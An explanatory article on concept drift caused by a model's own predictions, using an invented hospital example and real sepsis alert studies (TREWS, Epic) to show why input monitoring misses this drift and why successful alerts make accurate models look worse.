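# Concept drift caused by a model's own predictions

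## How can a model change the outcomes it predicts?

A model can change the outcomes it predicts when people act on its predictions. For example, a hospital might use a model to estimate the probability that a patient will deteriorate, based on the patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results. If a doctor sees a high score and treats the patient, the deterioration may never happen. Patients with the same age, blood pressure and laboratory results now do better than those in the old records used to fit the model. By prompting treatment, the model has changed the relation between its inputs and the outcome.

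Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is how common each kind of patient is. A risk model estimates P(Y|X), which is how often the event follows in patients of a given kind.

P(X) and P(Y|X) can each change without the other. If a ward begins to admit older patients but an 80-year-old's risk stays the same, only P(X) has changed. This is covariate shift (a covariate is an input). If 80-year-olds begin to fare better or worse, P(Y|X) has changed, and this is concept drift. Some papers use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y), including *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and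 Susnjak, 2025), which calls a change in P(Y|X) "concept shift". A deployed model can change either P(X) or P(Y|X). Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system that changes the mix of patients arriving at a hospital but not the link between symptoms and disease. They also describe a hospital readmission model that changes P(Y|X) because its high scores trigger preventive follow-up, so patients with the same inputs come back less often.

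### From score to record

A prediction can change its outcome when people act on it. A news report that oil will cost $20 more next week may lead people to buy at once and push the price past the forecast, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) takes this contrast from the historian Yuval Noah Harari and likens prognostic models for intensive care to the oil forecast, because such models are meant to improve what happens to the patient.

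Their example is septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection. From measurements of a patient with sepsis on a general ward, the model computes a score, the probability that the patient's blood pressure will drop too low within the next six hours. A clinician sees a high score and gives fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. The prediction affects the patient only through this action, so a score has no effect if nobody reads it. The treatment works and the blood pressure holds, so the outcome is Y = 0, and the hospital's database correctly records the label "no hypotension". But the clinician treated this patient because of the score, while the model estimated the probability from data on patients who fell ill before the score existed.

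The inputs also affect the outcome directly, since sicker patients tend to do worse whatever the model predicts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, show both effects in a causal diagram, with one arrow to the outcome Y from the inputs X and another from the prediction. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the prediction has no effect on Y. The strength of that effect depends on how people respond to the prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice, and they expect more problems when a long time passes between prediction and outcome.

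### Two outcomes for every patient

To determine what a treatment did, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Statisticians therefore give each patient two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have with standard care only, and Y(1) is the outcome with the extra treatment. Only one of them occurs. The probability P(Y(0)=1|X) is the untreated risk of patients with inputs X.

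The recorded risk is a mixture. Let π(X) be the share of patients with inputs X who receive the treatment. In the case of a single treatment, the relation that van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, use for any treatment policy comes to this:

P(Y=1|X) = (1 − π(X)) · P(Y(0)=1|X) + π(X) · P(Y(1)=1|X)

The formula holds if, among patients with the same X, treatment does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. It does not hold if, for example, a doctor chooses to treat patients who look worse in ways the inputs do not capture.

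Deploying a model changes π(X) but need not change either of the two risks on the right-hand side. P(Y|X) can therefore drift even when the disease, the drug and the patients' response to it all stay the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients a score of 0.40 and the other 800 a score of 0.05. At first nobody sees the scores and everyone receives standard care. The predicted event occurs in 80 of the 200 patients and 40 of the 800, so both scores equal the untreated risk. Real models often start from a similar position. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that developers derive a model's predictions from a period without the interventions that the model will later prompt.

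Researchers commonly judge scores like these by their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. This hospital's model is calibrated, since 40% of the patients with a score of 0.40 did have the event. Discrimination is the ability to rank people, usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with a tie counting as one half. Dividing every score by two would destroy the calibration without changing the ranking or the AUC. Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, as van Amsterdam and colleagues note.

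Now the hospital turns on an alert for the 200. All of them receive a treatment that halves their risk, and the other 800 receive the same care as before. For the 200, π(X) rises from 0 to 1 and the event rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, or from 80 events to 40. The mix of patients is still 200 to 800, so P(X) is unchanged, but P(Y=1|X) has halved for the 200. If clinicians had acted on a random half of the alerts, the event rate for the 200 would have been 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30.

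### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

The alert in this example is self-defeating because it makes the outcome it predicts less likely. Such a prediction is also called "self-negating", and in medicine the model is called a "victim of its own success". These names should not suggest failure, because changing the outcome can be the purpose of the prediction. Schools in some US districts use early warning systems to find students who may not graduate, and Kim and Perdomo (2022) observe in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that the districts consult the predictions in order to change who graduates.

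A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with the standard example from banking, in which a bank estimates that an applicant has a raised risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a harsher case with ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose chance of survival is at least 10%, and a model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. The patient does not receive ECMO and dies, so the recorded outcome matches the prediction.

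One such death proves little by itself, since the patient might have died on the machine too. The same difficulty arises in palliative care. A prediction of death that leads to comfort care is fatal for a patient whom curative treatment would have saved, but it does not change the outcome for a patient whom no such treatment could have saved. The effect is a difference between P(Y(0)=1|X) and P(Y(1)=1|X) in a group of patients, so it cannot be determined from a single patient's label.

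Whether a prediction defeats or fulfils itself depends on the action that follows the score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention doctors who give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and doctors who, when ventilators are scarce, keep them for the patients with a good outlook. A high risk score brings more care in the first case and less in the second. (Van Amsterdam and colleagues also use "self-fulfilling" in a narrower technical sense, for a model whose AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. That is a statement about a measure of accuracy, and it does not always coincide with the everyday meaning.)

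### Drift that comes from elsewhere

Patients' risks change for many reasons unrelated to a model, such as a new variant of a disease or a new treatment guideline. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this "intrinsic drift", and they call drift caused by a deployed model "performative drift". Fybish and Susnjak call the two kinds "exogenous" and "endogenous". Both can occur at once and hide each other. Suppose that in the invented hospital a new variant doubles the untreated risk of the 200 patients from 0.40 to 0.80 in the same month that the alert goes live. The treatment still halves the risk, so the recorded event rate stays at 0.40, as the model predicted.

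### History of the idea

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea from Morgenstern onward in their survey of performative prediction. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, working on prices, and Herbert Simon, working on election polls, partly answered Morgenstern by showing that a forecast could, under certain conditions, still come true after its publication had changed people's behaviour. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, then R(ŷ) = ŷ for at least one forecast, because a curve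 that starts at or above the diagonal and ends at or below it has to meet it somewhere.

Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find that forecast, the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Continuity is also a real restriction, and an alert that fires only above a cut-off may not meet it. In medicine, Lenert and colleagues took up the problem in *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* (2019). Perdomo and colleagues developed a theory for machine learning in a paper that first appeared in 2020. They borrowed the word "performative" from other fields. It goes back to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", does something by being spoken. Their theory centers on the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution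 of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ.

### Changing the outcome or changing the inputs

Under D(θ), inputs can change as well as outcomes, and in lending they do. Customers who learn what a credit model rewards may change their payment patterns to get a better score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hypothetical family that buys books because a model of students' success counts the number of books at home. The technical name for this is strategic classification. In the usual formal version, each person chooses the new inputs that bring the largest gain after subtracting the cost of changing them, and the person's outcome does not change as a result.

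When people change their inputs in response to a model, they generally change P(Y|X) as well as P(X), so the result is not just covariate shift. Suppose 800 applicants with tidy payment records default at a rate of 5% and 200 with untidy records at a rate of 20%. If 100 of the 200 tidy up their records just before applying and are no better able to repay, the tidy group now has 900 members and 40 + 20 = 60 expected defaults. The default rate among applicants with tidy records has risen from 5% to 6.7%.

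Kim and Perdomo study a narrower case, which they call outcome performativity, where a prediction can change the outcome of the person it concerns but not that person's recorded inputs. A warning about a student may change whether the student graduates, but it cannot change last year's test scores. A fixed function p*(x, ŷ) gives the probability of the outcome for a person with inputs x who receives the prediction ŷ. In the invented hospital, p* is 0.40 for a high-risk patient without an alert and 0.20 for the same patient with one. If a model f assigns its predictions from the inputs alone, the recorded risk is P(Y=1|X=x) = p*(x, f(x)). Replacing f can therefore change P(Y|X) even though p* and P(X) stay the same.

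The definition also assumes that a prediction about one person affects nobody else. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a school with a limited budget may help one student at the expense of another. The hospital fits the definition only if treating the 200 takes no staff or beds away from the 800.

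## Why does monitoring the inputs not reveal this drift?

Monitoring the inputs does not reveal this drift because an alert can change patients' outcomes without changing the inputs. In the invented hospital, the same kinds of patients arrive after deployment as before, and only their outcomes differ. Teams still monitor inputs, largely because inputs are available at once, while outcomes may arrive late or never. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry literature, reports that the distributions of features and predictions receive a lot of attention, but only two sources monitor concept drift. Detectors that work without outcomes rely on P(X) and P(Y|X) changing at the same time, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out, but an alert that prompts treatment can change P(Y|X) alone.

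### The argument

Suppose a monitor has no access to outcomes (called "labels" in machine learning). It computes a number T from a batch of inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold c. T might be the patients' average age, or the distance between this month's inputs and last year's.

Many monitors use the model's scores instead of the raw inputs. But a score is f(X), and f does not change while the hospital keeps the same model, so anything computed from the scores is still a function of the inputs. The same is true of the model's confidence and a neural network's internal representations.

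Now suppose that P(X) does not change and that patients arrive independently of one another. The batch then has the same distribution before and after deployment, and so does T:

Pr(alarm after deployment) = Pr(T > c) = Pr(alarm before deployment)

Before deployment there was no drift, so the probability on the right is the false-alarm rate. If the team chose c to give a false alarm in 5% of months, the monitor will also raise an alarm in 5% of months after deployment. The calculation does not include P(Y|X), so this rate stays the same however much P(Y|X) has changed. A larger batch does not help, because it only gives a better estimate of P(X).

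*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) makes this argument for monitors used in lending and fraud detection. It also suggests that disagreement between several models could signal concept drift. If none of the models changes, however, their disagreement also depends only on the inputs, so it can respond to the drift only if someone refits one of the models on recent outcomes.

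In the hospital, the monitor receives about 200 high scores and 800 low ones each month. If 20% of arriving patients are high-risk, the number of high scores among 1,000 patients has a standard deviation of about 13, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the number is below about 175 or above about 225. After the alert goes live, the number still varies around 200 by the same amount. The average score is still 0.12, which corresponds to 120 events, but the hospital now records 80. Among the 200 high-scoring patients, the treatment could prevent every event or double the number of events, and the alarm rate would still be 5%.

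Solozobov ran four common monitors on 1.37 million loans that the platform Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. To imitate concept drift, Solozobov flipped the repayment labels of 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onward, and left the borrowers' features unchanged. In all ten years, the four monitors gave the same readings as they did without the flips. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a companion study, reports a detection rate of 0% in all five of its monitoring periods when P(X) stayed the same. These experiments confirm that the software works as intended but add little to the argument, because the monitors never used the labels and so their readings could not have changed.

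### What unlabeled data can establish

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabeled data without assumptions about the shift. When we know the old joint distribution P(X,Y) and the new P(X) exactly, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy if and only if our assumptions leave just one possible new P(Y|X).

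Two common assumptions do leave just one. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same as before. Under label shift, the event becomes more or less common, but patients with the event have the same distribution of inputs as before, and so do patients without it. Both assumptions give the wrong answer for the hospital:

- Under covariate shift, the estimate is 0.40 × 200 + 0.05 × 800 = 120 events.
- Under label shift, we look for the event rate that would produce 20% high scores. Before deployment, 80 of the 120 patients with the event had a high score, and so did 120 of the 880 without it. With these proportions, only the old event rate of 12% gives 20% high scores, so the estimate is again 120 events.

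*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an earlier result about learning a new classifier rather than measuring the accuracy of an old one. The learner has labeled examples from one distribution but only unlabeled examples from the target distribution. The paper constructs two targets that have the same inputs but opposite labels, and that both fit the labeled examples. Any classifier's error rates on the two targets add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

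In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a similar construction for models that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. Their proof also covers rules that use random numbers, because a rule given the same inputs and random numbers returns the same output for both targets. They stress that the result does not rule out guarantees under an assumption that links the old distribution to the new one, such as covariate shift.

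Several recent methods detect harmful shifts without labels, and they rely on assumptions of this kind. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs. Their monitor raises an alarm when the share of cases with a high predicted error rises. To test how well the second model picks out large errors, they removed most members of certain groups from the training data and gradually brought them back, which changes the inputs. If the distribution of inputs does not change, neither does the distribution of predicted errors.

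*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws many alternative models roughly consistent with the training data and measures how much they disagree with the deployed model on new inputs. The method raises an alarm when the largest disagreement is unusually high. The proof that it detects deterioration assumes that the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same after deployment, but the hospital's alert changes that rule.

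Work from 2026 adds a small number of labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that monitors without labels fill in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, so they have to assume something about the model's calibration. In the hospital, such a monitor would fill in a risk of 0.40 for patients whose risk is now 0.20. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows in simulations that unlabeled inputs can make it easier to detect a change in P(Y|X) even when P(X) stays the same. That test also uses labeled data, so the result is consistent with the argument above.

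### When the drift reaches the inputs

The argument assumes that P(X) stays the same. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) makes the same assumption in its model of outcome performativity. The assumption is reasonable if the hospital scores each patient once, on admission, before anyone has acted. It often fails when the model scores the same patient repeatedly. Fluids raise a septic patient's blood pressure, so if blood pressure is an input, the next score will be lower.

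Suppose the hospital scores every patient on two consecutive days. Without treatment, the 200 high-risk patients score 0.40 on both days, which gives 400 high scores out of 2,000. With treatment, half of them score 0.05 on the second day, so there are 300 high scores, and their share falls from 20% to 15%. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on the test. The number of high scores usually varies by about 25 from month to month, so a drop of 100 is easy to detect statistically. But many companies use the population stability index (PSI), which adds up (a − b) · ln(a/b) over score ranges, where a is the new share of cases in a range and b the old share. A common rule treats a PSI above 0.2 as drift, and here the PSI is only about 0.02. If the team monitors only each patient's first score, the monitored scores show no change.

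People may also adapt to the model. In the lending example, the share of applicants with tidy payment records rose from 80% to 90%. An input monitor can detect this change, although the PSI is only about 0.08, but it cannot show that applicants with tidy records now default more often.

The mix of cases the model receives can also change. Gower-Winter and colleagues define a feedback loop as a prediction making similar cases more or less common in the future. For example, people who send malware or spam change what they send once a filter starts to catch it. Their proposed test looks for changes in how densely cases fill each region of the input space, so it can only detect performative drift that changes the inputs.

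Replacing the model can also set off a score monitor, since a new f can score the same patients differently. But the team already knows it replaced the model, and the change in scores does not show how the new model affects outcomes.

Even when the drift changes the inputs, an alarm is hard to interpret. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that a shift in the inputs does not by itself identify which mechanism changed. Fewer high scores on the second day could mean that the treatment works, that healthier patients are arriving, or that a blood-pressure monitor is faulty. The inputs may also already be changing so much that one more change is hard to notice. Even before Solozobov altered the Lending Club data, the PSI of the borrowers' features was above 0.5 in every year from 2009 to 2018, as borrowers and lending standards changed.

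### What treatment records add

A monitor can also use records of what staff did, which the inputs do not determine. Solozobov lists rejection rates and the volume of manual reviews as examples. The hospital's treatment log would immediately show that the number of high-risk patients receiving the extra treatment rose from 0 to 200.

The log records the treated share π(X), but not the patients' risk with or without the treatment. Its entries would be the same whether the treatment halved the risk, had no effect or did harm. If the team had a reliable estimate of the drug's effect from a clinical trial, they could predict how far the event rate should fall, provided the trial's result also held for this hospital's patients.

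A treatment log is still a useful warning, because it shows when P(Y|X) is likely to have changed and for which patients. It can miss unrecorded actions, such as a nurse checking on a patient more often after seeing a high score.

### Why outcomes help only in part

A monitor that receives outcomes can detect the drift, and in the hospital it would not need many. If the team follows up 50 patients with a score of 0.40, it will see about 10 events instead of the 20 the score predicts, a shortfall of nearly three standard deviations. Labeling a sample of cases, as *Time to Retrain?* proposes, can therefore be enough. Han and colleagues show that the number of labels needed per class grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

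But outcomes often arrive late. Whether a patient develops septic shock within six hours is known the same day, but according to Solozobov, it takes 30 to 180 days to find out whether a payment was fraudulent and 12 to 36 months to find out whether a consumer loan was repaid. By then a bank may have replaced the model, so the outcomes reflect the effects of the old one.

The team also has to choose the right quantity to monitor. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) warns that the connection between a model's loss and a change in P(Y|X) is loose. In the hospital, the mean squared difference between score and outcome falls from 0.086 to 0.078 after deployment, because fewer patients have the event and low scores have a smaller error when it does not happen. The test of Amoukou and colleagues looks for a rise in error, so it would not raise an alarm here even with every label.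 Comparing the event rate with the score would reveal the problem, since patients with a score of 0.40 now have the event only 20% of the time.

Even timely outcomes do not show why the event rate changed. A rate of 0.20 among the 200 could mean that the alert works and treatment has halved their risk. It could also mean that clinicians ignore the alert and a milder variant of the disease has halved the risk. The inputs and outcomes are the same in both cases, but switching off the alert would return the rate to 0.40 only in the first case. Comparing patients who received an alert with patients who did not does not distinguish these cases either, because the alert depends on the inputs. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore assign predictions at random in their test.

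## Why can a successful alert make an accurate model look wrong?

A successful alert can make an accurate model look wrong because the alert prevents some of the events the model predicted, and the usual metrics count each prevented event as a false alarm. In the invented hospital, the scores still correctly estimate patients' untreated risk after the alert goes live, but most measures of the model's accuracy get worse.

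### The metrics before and after the alert

The alert cuts the number of events among the 200 high-scoring patients from 80 to 40, while the other 800 still have 40.

Hospitals often judge an alert by its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerted patients who go on to have the event. The PPV falls from 80/200 = 40% to 40/200 = 20%, so four out of five alerts now look false. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the event who had a high score, falls from 80/120 = 67% to 40/80 = 50%. The model misses the same 40 patients as before, and they make up a larger share of the events only because treatment prevented 40 others. Specificity, the share of patients without the event who had a low score, falls from 760/880 = 86% to 760/920 = 83%.

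Before the alert, a random patient with the event scored higher than a random patient without it with probability 0.67 × 0.86 ≈ 0.58, and the two scores were equal with probability 0.38. Counting ties as one half gives an AUC of about 0.77. After the alert, these probabilities were 0.41 and 0.50, and the AUC was 0.66.

The effect is most visible in calibration. The predicted 0.40 is still the alerted patients' untreated risk, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat them. But a routine check would compare it with the observed 0.20, so the model would appear to overestimate their risk by a factor of two.

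A committee that looks only at the metrics might well switch the alert off, and the 40 events would return. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that clinicians can lose trust in a model that appears to overestimate risk, even though its use prevents harm.

### Do better models appear to degrade faster?

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh claimed in their 2019 paper that the more a model and its interventions improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. The table shows why, using the invented hospital. The model and the patients stay the same, and only the effectiveness of the treatment changes.

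| Events the treatment prevents among the 200 | PPV | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0 of 80) | 40% | 67% | 0.77 |
| Half (40 of 80) | 20% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Seven eighths (70 of 80) | 5% | 20% | 0.50 |
| All (80 of 80) | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

If treatment prevents seven eighths of the events among alerted patients, their risk falls to 5%, the same as everyone else's, and the scores seem to rank patients no better than chance. If it prevents all of them, only low-scoring patients have the event, and the AUC drops below 0.5, as if the model ranked patients backwards.

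The quality of the model matters too, though less. Suppose a weaker model, with an AUC of 0.62 before deployment, also alerts for 200 patients, but these include only 50 of the 120 patients who would have the event. The same treatment, which halves the risk, now prevents 25 events, and the AUC falls to 0.53, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.10 for the better model. How fast the decline appears also depends on the staff. If they acted on only half of the alerts, the better model's AUC would fall to 0.72.

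A successful alert can make an accurate model look wrong when a high score leads to effective extra care. If a high score instead leads staff to withhold care, the metrics can improve while patients do worse. A falling AUC also doesn't prove that an alert is helping. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that if clinicians consistently follow the model's advice, apparent poor performance could be a sign of success and could justify wider use. But consistent adherence does not show that the alert succeeded, because the treatment might be useless and a milder variant of the disease might have lowered the event rate.

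### The reply of Sperrin and colleagues

Lenert and colleagues doubted that refitting a model is always the best response to this apparent decline. They recommended building the interventions into the model and monitoring its performance closely. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in the same journal that year with *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*. They agreed that surveillance is needed but argued that adding treatments, or stand-ins for them, to the model is not enough.

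A model that uses treatment as an input can misjudge the treatment's effect when doctors know something the records omit. Suppose the hospital's 200 high-scoring patients have identical recorded inputs, but 100 have an untreated risk of 0.60 and the other 100 have an untreated risk of 0.20. Doctors can tell the two groups apart at the bedside and treat only the sicker 100, whose risk falls by half to 0.30. The records then contain 30 events among the treated patients and 20 among the untreated, so the model estimates a risk of 0.30 with treatment and 0.20 without it. The treatment seems to raise the risk by half, and the estimated untreated risk is half the true average of 0.40.

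Sperrin and colleagues argue that a model meant to trigger an intervention should estimate the risk "if we do not intervene", P(Y(0)=1|X), which they call the treatment-naive prediction. Otherwise, the model can label high-risk patients as low-risk because doctors successfully treated similar patients in the past. Once a model estimates the untreated risk, its developers can also estimate the risk under each available treatment and compare them.

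Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than ordinary prediction, particularly when doctors adjust treatment over time. For example, a doctor gives fluids because a patient's blood pressure is low, the fluids raise it, and the next reading influences the next decision. An analyst who adjusts for the later reading removes part of the effect of the earlier fluids, but one who ignores it confuses the effect of the later treatment with the patient's condition. Ordinary regression cannot solve this problem, so Sperrin and colleagues call for specialist methods.

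The reply is right on the narrow question, since any model that simply includes treatment as an input fails in the example above. But causal methods alone do not solve the problem, because in the example they would also need a record of whatever the doctors noticed at the bedside.

### When treatment or attention creates the label

So far the label has recorded the event correctly. In many hospitals the label also depends on what doctors did, so an alert can raise the model's apparent accuracy.

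Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the main example, because researchers usually identify it from combinations of entries in the patient's record. The widely used Sepsis-3 definition requires signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected if staff had taken a culture of a body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period. Under this rule, a patient with sepsis whom nobody treats never receives the label. A patient may also receive the label because an alert led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which is called label contamination.

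Suppose the treatment in the invented hospital has no effect, and 20 of the 200 alerted patients have organ dysfunction from a cause other than infection. The alert leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for these 20, so the hospital now records 100 events among the 200 instead of 80. The PPV rises from 40% to 50%, sensitivity from 67% to 71% and the AUC from 0.77 to 0.80, although the model has not improved and no patient is better off.

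Closer watching can raise the metrics by the same amount. If nurses measure the blood pressure of alerted patients every hour instead of every four hours, they will notice brief drops they would otherwise have missed. Finding 20 more cases this way also gives an AUC of 0.80. These cases are real, but the nurses may be missing similar ones among the 800 patients they watch less closely, so the comparison between the two groups is unfair.

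Prevention lowers the model's apparent accuracy, while label contamination and closer watching raise it. These effects can cancel out. If treatment prevents 40 events among the 200 flagged patients and the alert adds 40 positive labels, the hospital records 80 events among them, as it did before the alert. The total number of recorded events, PPV, sensitivity, AUC and calibration are unchanged.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that doctors' decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. Doctors order lactate tests to assess suspected sepsis, and such an order is a legitimate input if it is already in the record when the model computes its score. But the order means a doctor is already worried, so a model that relies on such orders can be accurate without warning anyone of anything new.

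### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert, screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years. Researchers later identified sepsis in 9,805 encounters (2.1%), and TREWS had flagged 82% of those cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of the ones they evaluated. Use of the tool was associated with a 1.85-hour reduction in the median time to the first antibiotic order. The tool may not account for the whole difference, because doctors who respond promptly to alerts may also be quicker in other ways.

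*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses TREWS as its leading example of treatment altering the outcome that a model predicts. According to the paper, TREWS estimates a patient's probability of septic shock under standard care alone, and its use reduced deaths in hospital and organ failure. If so, its scores should look too high when compared with the septic shock that the hospitals recorded. The sensitivity of 82% doesn't show how large that effect was, because the hospitals measured sensitivity while the alert was in use.

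The effect may also change over time. Feng and colleagues note that clinicians' willingness to engage with TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it. If trust grows, doctors will treat more of the alerted patients, and the same model will seem to get worse from year to year. Evaluating the model only on untreated patients does not easily solve this, since they mostly have low scores. In the invented hospital, all the untreated patients have the same score of 0.05, so the model's AUC among them is 0.5 by definition.

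### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the usual alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

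The evidence suggests that successful alerts did not cause this model's low AUC. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the 2021 study left out hospitalizations that were eligible for alerts, so treatment prompted by the model cannot explain the result. Treatment would also need a very large effect to lower the AUC from 0.77 to 0.63. In the invented hospital, where staff treat every alerted patient, it would have to prevent 60% of the events. A researcher on the 2021 study gave a simpler explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and the two analyses differed on what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

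Kamran and colleagues then measured how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

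| Predictions included | AUC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model did no better than chance on predictions made before doctors had acted. Antibiotic orders were among its inputs, so much of its apparent skill probably came from the doctors' decisions. Part of the decline occurred because early predictions have less data to work with. A simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders, also declined, from 0.60 to 0.51.

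Excluding predictions made after the first order stops the model from benefiting from doctors' orders, but treatment still affects the label. A patient who scores high, receives antibiotics early and never meets the sepsis criteria still counts as a false alarm. The AUC of 0.47 may therefore understate how well the model predicts untreated risk. Kamran and colleagues doubt that alerts distorted their result, because it was close to the 2021 study's. But their argument covers only treatment prompted by the model, and doctors who treat early on their own initiative also prevent sepsis.

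Epic objected on different grounds. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organizations had studied the model under different workflows and published on its positive impact on patients. The model could help patients despite a low AUC, but showing that would take separate evidence. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found patients did not get antibiotics sooner when doctors used the model.

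### Evidence from live deployments

Wong and colleagues come closest to observing these effects in routine use. They evaluated the second version of the Epic model, released in 2022, on 227,091 encounters from the period just after each of four US health systems switched to it. Staff saw the new version's alerts while the old version ran silently. Across the four systems, AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

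Wong and colleagues caution that the alerts may have changed how often and when clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, which may have inflated the model's accuracy. This could also bias the comparison between versions. If only the new version flags a patient, the alert may prompt the orders that create the sepsis label, and the case then counts as a success for the new version and a miss for the old one. If the alert instead prevents sepsis, it would count as a false alarm for the new version.

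The researchers think the distortion was small because the incidence of sepsis did not change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. Both points are reasonable, but neither is decisive. Incidence would also stay constant if prevention and label contamination cancelled out, and the historical rates already included any influence of the old alerts.

The new version's accuracy barely fell when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUC was then 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that the new version depends much less on doctors' orders than the old one did. Yang and colleagues add that a doctor may suspect the illness before ordering anything, and that restricting the predictions also changes the mix of patients. The small drop is therefore not an exact measure of how much doctors'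 judgment contributes to the model's accuracy.

The label also affects how early a warning seems. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians at three medical centers read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At three of the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study, the typical warning came less than 7.5 hours before that onset, so some warnings that look early may come when a doctor would already be treating the patient.

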